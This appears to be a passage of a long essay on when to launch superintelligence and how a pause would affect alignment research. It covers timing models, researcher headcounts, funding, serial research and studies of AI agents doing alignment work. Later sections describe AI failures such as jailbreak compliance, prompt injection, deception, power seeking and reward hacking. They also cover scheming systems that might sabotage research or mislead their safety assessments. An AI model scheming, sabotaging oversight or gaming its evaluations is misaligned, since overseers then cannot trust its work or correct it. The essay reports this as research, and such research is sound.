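| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

These value judgments change the wait by less than a year when safety improves quickly, but they determine whether to launch now or wait for decades when it improves by 1% a year or less. So if alignment research were going badly, people who agree on the technical facts could still disagree completely about a pause.

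### How high is the background death rate?

Carlsmith thinks the 2.5% figure is considerably too high, though he says he hasn't fully worked out why his figure differs. He uses 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives almost the same rate.

The gap between 2.5% and 0.75% probably arises because death rates rise with age. If everyone faced the same risk every year, an average of 40 remaining years would mean that 2.5% die each year. But a young person can have 50 or 60 years left and almost no chance of dying this year. For a delay of a few years, 0.75% is the better figure. It becomes less accurate over several decades, because the people alive today will age and a larger share of them will die each year.

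With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% lengthens the wait in the simplified calculation from about 9 years to about 20. With progress of 1% a year, the same change replaces an immediate launch with a wait of about 15 years. Allowing for ageing would shorten the 20-year and 15-year waits somewhat.

Carlsmith concludes that a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers misalignment risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A fall of 1 point roughly offsets individual deaths during that year, and a fall of 0.1 points offsets the risk to civilisation as a whole. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. His threshold is, if anything, slightly too strict, because the loss from waiting a year is *m*(1 − *P*), where *m* is the annual death rate and *P* is the misalignment risk. With a death rate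 of 0.75% and a risk of 50%, the risk needs to fall by only about 0.4 points a year.

Better medicine would also lower the risk of dying during a delay. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that is sure to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fifty years of safety research would then expose people to about as much risk of death as ten years does now. Some people suggest freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Carlsmith replies that even a 50% chance of revival would only halve the background risk, and he thinks the chance is well below that.

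### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore them. From their point of view, individual deaths during a delay matter less than the chance that civilisation is destroyed before it can build a safe superintelligence. Carlsmith puts this chance at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century, rounding up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%.

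If future people count, and background risk is 0.1% a year and safety progress 10% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk from AI falls to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 39 years. If only living people count and their death rate is 2.5% a year, the wait is about 9 years. With safety progress of 1% a year, the wait is about 170 years if future people count and zero if only living people do. So if future people count, the practical limit on a delay is how long anyone can enforce it.

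The calculation assumes that the world becomes no more dangerous during the delay. Carlsmith worries that AI will make biological weapons easier to produce before defences catch up. If the background risk rose to 1% a year, the 39-year wait would shrink to 17 years. But he also thinks the years after a successful launch might still be dangerous, in which case an early launch would remove less of the background risk than the model assumes.

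He also criticises advocates of restraint who would continue a pause until there is a formal proof of safety, or who support a pause when the risk is 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling. In the 39-year example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 1%. Waiting longer, for near certainty, would expose civilisation to more danger from other causes than it removed from AI.

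Bostrom summarises earlier work by economists and philosophers on versions of this trade-off. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk. In Binder's 2021 model, waiting carries a background risk and launching carries a one-off risk. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk. If safety means the chance that a launch succeeds, this is equivalent to the rule derived above, because that chance grows at the proportional rate *sP*/(1 − *P*), which equals *m* when *P* = *m*/(*m* + *s*).

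In 2024, Jones asked how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, growth justifies little risk. If the AI also reduces mortality, the total risk worth accepting becomes much larger. Because the yearly risk is constant, the model can't show what safety research would gain from a delay. Houlden later explored extensions in which pausing or investing in safety reduces the risk.

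### Paying for a delay by other means

These models also make it possible to evaluate a delay during which alignment research makes no progress but governments reduce the other dangers of superintelligence. In the earlier example, halving those dangers raised the chance of survival from 72% to 76%. Waiting for that improvement is worthwhile as long as background risk during the delay lowers the chance of survival by less than four percentage points.

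If civilisation faces a background risk of 0.1% a year, the improvement is worth a delay of up to 54 years. If only living people count, it is worth about seven years at an annual death rate of 0.75% and about two at 2.5%. These figures assume that the background risk is separate from the dangers that governments reduce. The case for a long delay without alignment progress therefore depends heavily on how much weight we give future generations. For someone who cares only about people alive today, a delay would be worthwhile only if governments acted quickly or achieved much more.

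### Objections to counting only people alive today

The discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was largely about its moral assumptions. Jan Kulveit objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what living people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. In his view, the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own preferences. Carlsmith makes the related point that if the model described people's interests correctly, they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. They plainly aren't, and it isn't clear that they are making a mistake.

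Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from the person-affecting view, which is one element of a more complicated ethics and not his overall position. He left the risk to future generations for another paper. He also pointed out that concern for relatives may lead people with young children to want a longer wait and people with elderly parents to want a shorter one.

Habryka was harsher, and compared the approach to planning on behalf of a sociopath who would risk killing anyone to avoid dying. By the same reasoning, he argued, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. He also imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, he said, although nobody alive would lose any years of life. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom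 describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Others think future generations get too much weight in this debate. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that the risk of extinction exempts AI from ordinary policy analysis. A commenter on Bostrom's paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom observed that governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on protecting future ones. Habryka answered that governments do plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them.

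Even a modest concern for later generations makes the acceptable delay much longer. The commenter who found the error in the table also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay for living people is eight months, and they can expect to live 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, which by Bostrom's formula lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. The same sacrifice lengthened every wait in the table by at least four years. The commenter acknowledged, however, that the sacrifice achieves nothing where safety makes no progress.

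Another weak point is that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. A commenter argued that most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet that plan would leave survivors who could have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think a 97% chance of extinction is worse. Bostrom answered that 97% is the threshold for raising average life expectancy, not for acceptable risk, and that his later versions of the model take more into account. The commenter replied that those versions have the same problem at whatever level of risk remains at the launch date.

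Some critics said that ordinary medical research or less general AI might extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. Others worried about outcomes worse than death, which the model doesn't include, such as a small group using aligned AI to dominate everyone else permanently. A delay that made such outcomes less likely would be worth more than the model implies, and this too could happen without progress in alignment.

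If safety work progresses steadily, a three-year wait calculated today becomes a two-year wait next year, because the risk falls towards a threshold that stays the same. A commenter objected that next year's calculation would give three years again, so nobody would ever launch. That seems mistaken, because it would happen only if the risk hadn't fallen. Bostrom worries that people might keep putting the launch off, but because of human impatience and politics rather than the arithmetic.

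### How much would each year lower the risk?

The rate of safety progress affects the result more than almost anything else. Bostrom doesn't measure it, but tabulates results for rates from 0% to 99% a year. In the table he also assumes that each year cuts the risk by the same proportion, which is doubtful if researchers solve the easier problems first. He lets the rate vary in later versions.

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, 75% in Plan E and 7% in Plan A, give a rough upper limit. If Plan A's ten years of safety work accounted for the whole difference, the risk would fall by about 21% a year. With a starting risk of 75%, the simplified rule would then give a wait of about 9 years using Bostrom's death rate, or about 13 using Carlsmith's.

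The true effect of time must be smaller, since Plan A also involves more effort. If time accounted for only half of that rate, the wait with Bostrom's death rate would grow to about 12 years, because progress would be slower but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. These figures don't fit Bostrom's model exactly, since a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, but they suggest that someone with views like Greenblatt's could defend a pause of around ten years even if only living people count, provided that the years went into safety work.

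## How many alignment researchers there are and what they could do with more time

A ten-year pause spent on safety work would need people to do it, and there are few of them. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, includes about 600 people in technical AI safety research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The 2022 version included about 300 technical researchers, the number Linch and Emrik used when they argued about buying time.

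### Counting the people

The 2025 count measures full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. Its compiler listed 70 technical organisations and estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The 68 organisations still active had 620 people in total, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Technical safety covers more than alignment, and about 120 of the 620 work at organisations that the list classes under evaluation or security, which mainly test AI systems or protect them from attack.

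The true number is probably higher. The list leaves out academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, and it includes few Chinese groups. It counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, while a member of the centre estimated 18. The list also overcounts in places, as one organisation appears twice. But one reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, perhaps because the compiler kept finding people who were already in the field. If that pattern continues, the real figure for 2025 is 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people.

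A curve fitted to the data suggests that the number of safety researchers grows by 21% a year. This may be too low, because the compiler assumed that every organisation had always had its current staff, which puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. Research on AI capabilities has probably grown faster still. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 a few years later, and one rough estimate puts the growth of capabilities research as a whole at 30 to 40% a year. If the number of capabilities researchers grew by 35% a year and the number of safety researchers by 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would halve about every six years.

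There is no equally detailed headcount for 2026, but published research has grown steeply. One project used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the project could check, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth comes from people whom a count of safety organisations would miss. But the category is broad and includes work that would do little to align a superintelligence.

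### Money has grown faster than staff

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research.

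The estimates for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and they include policy work and defences against biological and cyber attacks. They exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Even so, philanthropic funding roughly tripled in a year, and nothing suggests that the number of experienced researchers did. A shortage of money can still stop a particular project, but it no longer seems to hold back the field as a whole.

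### Why growth makes later years more valuable

If the field has 1,000 researchers and grows by 20% a year, it supplies 1,000 researcher-years in the first year, about 7,400 over the first five years, and about 2,500 in the sixth. A delay that extends the available time from five years to six therefore adds a fifth more time but about a third more research.

Emrik assumed that the field would stay at 300 researchers, which gave a break-even delay of 12 days. If the field instead starts at 600 and grows by 21% a year, it reaches about 4,000 by the end of the decade, and the break-even delay drops to less than a day.

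This arithmetic assumes that the field can keep growing at the same rate for ten years and that the four-thousandth researcher adds as much as the first. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

### What limits the field's growth

Training programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026. At 21% growth, the organisations in the 2025 count would add only about 130 jobs in a year. Some people attend more than one fellowship, and others will find work at universities or companies outside the count, but there are clearly far more trained beginners than jobs for them.

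A shortage of supervisors limits how many junior alignment researchers organisations can hire. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can already work alone. The interviewees also expected demand for junior staff to fall over the next two to five years, as AI tools take over routine work and experienced engineers get more out of them than beginners do.

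A simple model with invented figures shows why money can't quickly remove this limit. Suppose each senior researcher trains two newcomers at a time, and each newcomer needs four years before training others. The number of senior researchers then triples every four years, or grows by about 32% a year. If each can train only one newcomer, growth is about 19% a year. A larger budget changes neither rate unless it shortens the training or attracts people who are already experienced, but four more years would triple the number of senior researchers in the first case and double it in the second.

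Experienced people from other fields have tried to move into AI safety, with mixed results. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews in 2026, describes professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, government and other areas. It reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet posts stay empty for months. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organisations openly prefer an empty post to a bad hire. That preference is reasonable if the field has decades, but leaving posts empty loses valuable time if advanced AI is a few years away. Many of these jobs are in operations or policy, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about research.

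Some research also needs things that only AI companies have. MATS describes the work of building safety methods into commercial systems, where a change that reduces harmful answers mustn't make the system worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody outside the leading companies can study this properly, and the companies mostly fill such jobs from their existing engineers. Outsiders can't buy access to an unreleased model, though they can more easily buy computing power, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged the groups it supports to ask for larger compute budgets.

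Funders are also short of staff. By one estimate from early 2026, 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give away $250 million in 2026, but the foundation has publicly named only three people on the relevant team.

New organisations take time to grow even when they succeed. Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI systems develop during training, began with $143,000 in August 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), and later merged with Resolution. It had about eight staff in the 2025 count, and three years passed between its first grant and Resolution's $160 million. FAR.AI, a nonprofit with about 15 people in the same count, secured commitments of more than $30 million during 2025 to expand its research, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million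 in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is about $2 million per person. Coefficient Giving argues that groups "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans", so it values money given today above money given in two years.

The main limit on alignment research during a long pause may be a lack of well-posed problems. Most organisations in the MATS interviews currently want researchers who can run experiments quickly within an established programme. Such a programme can employ many people, but somebody has to invent it first. MATS suggests that one more person who can set a research agenda may be worth more than several who can carry one out. If the existing agendas prove inadequate, hiring thousands of people to pursue them won't help much.

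### Research that can't be shared out

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares distinguishes parallelizable alignment research, which many people can do at once, from serial research, which requires one line of thought over many years. Observing how current AI systems behave is mostly parallelizable, because different people can make different observations at the same time. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is mostly serial, because each step needs the one before.

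Soares describes a toy model in which aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and hiring more people doesn't speed up any of them. If human-level AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 person-years of parallelizable work, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces.

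In the same model, with 24 years left, a two-year pause would make the difference between failure and success, while a thousand extra researchers would change nothing. The pause would achieve nothing if only ten years were left. Soares doesn't offer these figures as estimates, but he expects calendar time to be a key resource for alignment.

Soares's examples of serial work include Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* takes up these examples and asks whether researchers could divide such problems. Soares thinks a field may sometimes need a new generation that learned a half-finished theory early and is young enough to see the problem afresh. He sees this pattern in the history of quantum physics and mathematical analysis. A pause would have to last decades for such a generation to grow up.

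Several commenters on the essay disagreed. One pointed out that nearly all of Soares's examples come from theory, whereas engineering can often absorb many more people, as it does in wartime. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme. Someone replied that nobody yet knows what aligning a powerful system would involve even in principle, so there is no engineering project to staff. Once somebody works that out, a very large number of engineers could help. On this view, the serial stage comes first, and its length is hard to predict.

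Another commenter thought that practical alignment methods, without a full theory, might be good enough for AI at about the human level, and that the people using them could improve them before building anything stronger. Others doubted that people can get far on a problem like this without experiments. Interpretability, for example, has produced findings that build on one another, so empirical work is partly serial too. It is also hard to know in advance which work is serial, since a small experiment may show that a theory is mistaken and save a researcher ten years of work on it.

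If Soares is right, the field has grown mostly in the research that least needs extra time. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming make up 73% of the safety papers in the conference data. The area closest to what he has in mind is agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed minds, which accounts for 27 of the 2,328 papers, or about 1%. It also had about 1% of the researchers active in 2025, eight out of 620, after the ten listed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, stopped in 2024. Conference papers understate this work because much of it appears elsewhere. But extra years help with a serial problem only if someone is working on it, and almost nobody could be doing so during a pause.

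Some of the new money may change this. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. More people can also make several independent attempts at the same serial problem, though they would still need the time each attempt takes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty.

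### Diminishing returns to added researchers

Economists often describe research that gains less and less from extra people with a power law. If *N* is the number of researchers and *a* a constant,

yearly progress = *a* × *N*^λ

with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. To finish the same research in 1/*k* of the time, the field needs *k*^(1/λ) times as many people:

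| λ | Extra progress from doubling the researchers | Researchers needed to halve the time | Researchers needed to do ten years' work in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 times as many | 5 times as many |
| 0.7 | 62% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4 times | 25 times |
| 0.3 | 23% | 10 times | about 210 times |

Hiring more researchers can replace time fairly cheaply in the first row, but hardly at all in the last. If λ is 0.5, a field of 1,000 would have to grow to 25,000 people to do ten years' work in two, and it could not find enough mentors for the newcomers.

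The formula also changes the choice between doing research and buying time. One extra researcher adds about *a*λ*N*^(λ−1) a year, while a delay gives everyone another *a* × *N*^λ a year. Over *n* years the break-even delay becomes

*m* = λ × *n* / *N*

which is Emrik's figure multiplied by λ. If λ is 0.5, his 12 days become 6. Diminishing returns make another researcher worth less compared with another day for all of them. They also make growth count for less. In the earlier example of a field growing 20% a year, a sixth year adds 26% to the research done in the first five when λ is 0.5, instead of 33%.

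A power law may still overstate what hiring can do, because it implies that research can go arbitrarily fast if enough people join. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that research speed has a ceiling at any given time. He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it and then repeat the process several times. In his model, effective research effort is limited by the supply of researchers or the ability to divide and recombine their work, whichever is scarcer.

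Trammell writes about AI systems that do research, but both bottlenecks he describes also affect people. Some experiments have steps that must be done in order. Researchers also have to find tasks that don't overlap, learn from each other and combine their results. Better ways of organising research raise the ceiling, but they also take time to develop.

He says hardly anyone has studied how large these effects are. He suggests giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed period, and recording when extra agents start to duplicate work. The results would be more informative about well-defined problems than about the theoretical work that concerns Soares, where most of the job is finding the problem.

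### Would a pause attract researchers or lose them?

If companies stopped developing more capable systems, some of their researchers might turn to safety. An old guess by Linch put the number of people in capabilities research at 30,000. If only 5% of them switched, safety would gain 1,500 people, more than twice its 2025 headcount. They would need less training than most newcomers because they already know how to work with large models, and those who stayed at their companies would also have access that outsiders lack. Coefficient Giving already wants staff at leading AI companies to start safety projects, and offers to fund them through Project Tailwind.

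Some indirect evidence suggests that disruption brings people into the field. Five interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* linked the recent wave of applicants to growing public concern about AI and to job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies. A pause could well produce both. But the same interviews show that the field is slow to take in people it says it needs, so if 1,500 arrived suddenly, most of them might be left waiting. Companies moved some staff to safety during the pauses of 2026, but those pauses were too short to show whether people would stay in the field for years.

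A pause could also make safety work seem less urgent. The two main reasons Coefficient Giving gives for spending faster are that transformative AI may be only a few years away and that it expects more donors soon. It also considers most of its work worthwhile even if AI takes much longer, so its spending might slow during a pause but probably wouldn't collapse. The number of safety papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, shortly after ChatGPT made AI progress visible to the public. If new models attract researchers to safety, a long period without them could have the opposite effect, though a government willing to impose a pause would presumably be worried enough to pay for research.

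Some of the money also depends on the AI industry doing well. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for about 13% of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026, and funders hope for donations from Anthropic staff if the company goes public. A pause that lowered the value of these companies would reduce both sources of funding. AI companies employed about 14% of the safety researchers in the 2025 count, although during a pause they could keep paying these researchers from sales of existing systems.

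The evidence doesn't settle whether the field would grow or shrink, but the difference may matter less than it seems. If λ is 1, a field that grows by 20% a year does as much research over a ten-year pause as today's field would do in 26 years, and one that shrinks by 10% a year does as much as today's field would do in six and a half. If λ is 0.5, the figures are about 16 years and 8 years. So even a field that lost almost two-thirds of its people by the end of the pause would get a good deal of research done, provided that those who stayed worked on problems that more time can solve.

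## AI systems that do alignment research

Automated alignment research is alignment research that AI systems do mostly or wholly by themselves. It would avoid the years of training and the shortage of mentors that hold back the human field, because a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts. The team later collapsed, but one of its leaders, Jan Leike, now runs alignment research at Anthropic and still thinks the idea can work.

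Automation would make each month of delay more productive. Under the power law for added researchers, with an exponent of 0.4, 100 times as much labour would produce about as much research in a month as six months do now (100^0.4 ≈ 6.3). Faster thinking would add to this, but projects would not speed up as much as the thinking does. If an AI system thinks ten times as fast as a person, but half of a project's time goes to experiments that take as long as before, the project still needs 55% of the original time.

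Copies of one model may also duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, which would lower the exponent relating labour to progress. With an exponent of 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour gives only 2.5 times the progress.

### The case for automation

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries most about AI systems speeding up capabilities research while safety still depends on people, who are too few and too slow to solve the harder versions of the alignment problem. A civilisation would then have to hold back AI development for longer than he expects it to manage, so he wants AI systems to do as much alignment research as possible during a short pause.

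Carlsmith aims first for an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would be such a system. He thinks it is probably much easier. If people could have solved the whole alignment problem alone, they could also solve it with this system's help, and sooner. The argument doesn't show that people can solve it either way, and Carlsmith accepts that even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough.

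Carlsmith expects any AI system capable of taking over to be capable of first-rate alignment research. The difficulty is getting it to do that research safely, which depends partly on whether people can tell good work from bad. Experiments can test empirical claims, such as a claim that a training method reduces deception. For conceptual research, people often have to rely mostly on their own reasoning. Carlsmith would automate empirical research first and use it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research.

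### Ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried automation where success is easiest to measure. They chose ten ways in which AI models misbehave:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing
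- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then posted the result for the other four to build on. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

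Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero overall.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents found methods that worked on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

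Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers all had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, and each could work for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the human researchers received $150.

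The paper rightly doesn't treat this as a direct comparison. The people had one attempt and saw no results, whereas the agents' figure was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. The geometric mean also penalizes a single attempt heavily, because weakness on one benchmark brings the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better.

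According to Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six researchers, and in the same summary the agents' best method is only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents tended to converge, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used a single published technique. This convergence is a reason to expect a low exponent for copies of one model, although the variety of the agents' ideas had no clear relation to their scores.

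### How far the results carry

The blog version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They checked general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so the methods may have damaged other abilities.

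The researchers also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, which automated research would eventually have to do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also guided its work by the same automated audit that produced the final score, so 65% may overstate how well aligned the model became.

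Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that gives reason for caution about such scores. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. On a scale where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means the strong model's full ability, they reached 0.97 in five days, while two people had reached 0.23 in seven. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that when Anthropic applied the best method to a commercial model, the improvement was not statistically significant.

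If agents can greatly reduce a failure in two days once good benchmarks for it exist, a long delay adds little for such failures. A delay could matter much more for failures that appear only when an AI system works on its own for days. If each attempt took a week, five agents making 150 attempts between them would need 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues worry that slow feedback could make alignment fall behind capabilities, where researchers get feedback more easily. They also point out that agents have nothing to test their attempts against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

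### Agents with an open-ended question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on less well-defined work. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, the model Chen and colleagues used. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

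They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had begun with ideas similar to the original authors'. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

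Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and a 24-hour extension didn't rescue either paper. The agents therefore gained little from more computing power and time, because they couldn't tell what to do with them. If this holds generally, open-ended research that relies on agents during a pause will still have to wait for people to choose the problems and notice dead ends.

This evidence is early and comes from two papers. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask any people to answer the same questions in six days, and many people would presumably have failed too. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults.

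Neither study covers newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi describes in *AI #195* as part of a very fast advance. But METR's disappointing results with model-designed evaluations suggest that poor research judgment persists in models newer than Opus 4.8.

David Africa, who graded the personas paper, expects the cost of doing research to fall sharply while human judgment remains scarce. Africa recommends that the field stop paying for more people to implement ideas and invest in senior researchers who can choose good ones. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also disputes the idea that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities. Based on that idea, some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

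### Research that people can't judge

AI systems could produce a convincing but false case that their successor is safe without trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a series of AI systems, each of which helps people estimate the chance that the next is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective.

Researchers cannot test whether a powerful AI system is aligned by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal. Training an AI system on human approval makes its work look right to people, so the remaining errors are the ones people are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones and may produce more research than reviewers can check carefully.

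Combining the evidence is difficult even when every paper is sound. Suppose a new system is as likely to be scheming as safe, and ten papers each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption, and there is still a 20% chance that the assumption is false and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 10%, a hundred times higher.

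Other sciences correct mistakes like this when later experiments fail. In alignment, the failed experiment might be the release of a misaligned system that nobody can withdraw. Errors can also build up over a series of systems. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is 60%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 90%. A delay would be very valuable if it raised the accuracy of each assessment from 95% to 99%.

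More time for human review may not be enough, because Bowkis and colleagues focus on questions where human judgment is systematically wrong. They see two main ways forward. One is to train AI systems on work that people can check, and learn to predict when the systems' skill will carry over to work that people can't check. The other is to break a hard judgment into easier parts, though existing methods handle evidence with shared weaknesses poorly. Both are unsolved research problems, so if a delay passed without progress on them, people could end up with a lot of alignment research that they have little reason to trust.

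Human checking also limits how much automation can speed up alignment research. If checking makes up a tenth of the work and only people can do it, progress can't exceed ten times the human rate, however many copies of an AI system a company runs.

### AI researchers that are themselves misaligned

A scheming AI system might sabotage alignment research or hold back its best ideas. Some people who distrust automated alignment research expect any AI system that can do serious science to reflect on what it wants and turn against its developers. On this view, people would have to solve much of alignment before they could safely delegate it. Others object that alignment research makes AI systems think about especially dangerous subjects, such as human psychology and computer security.

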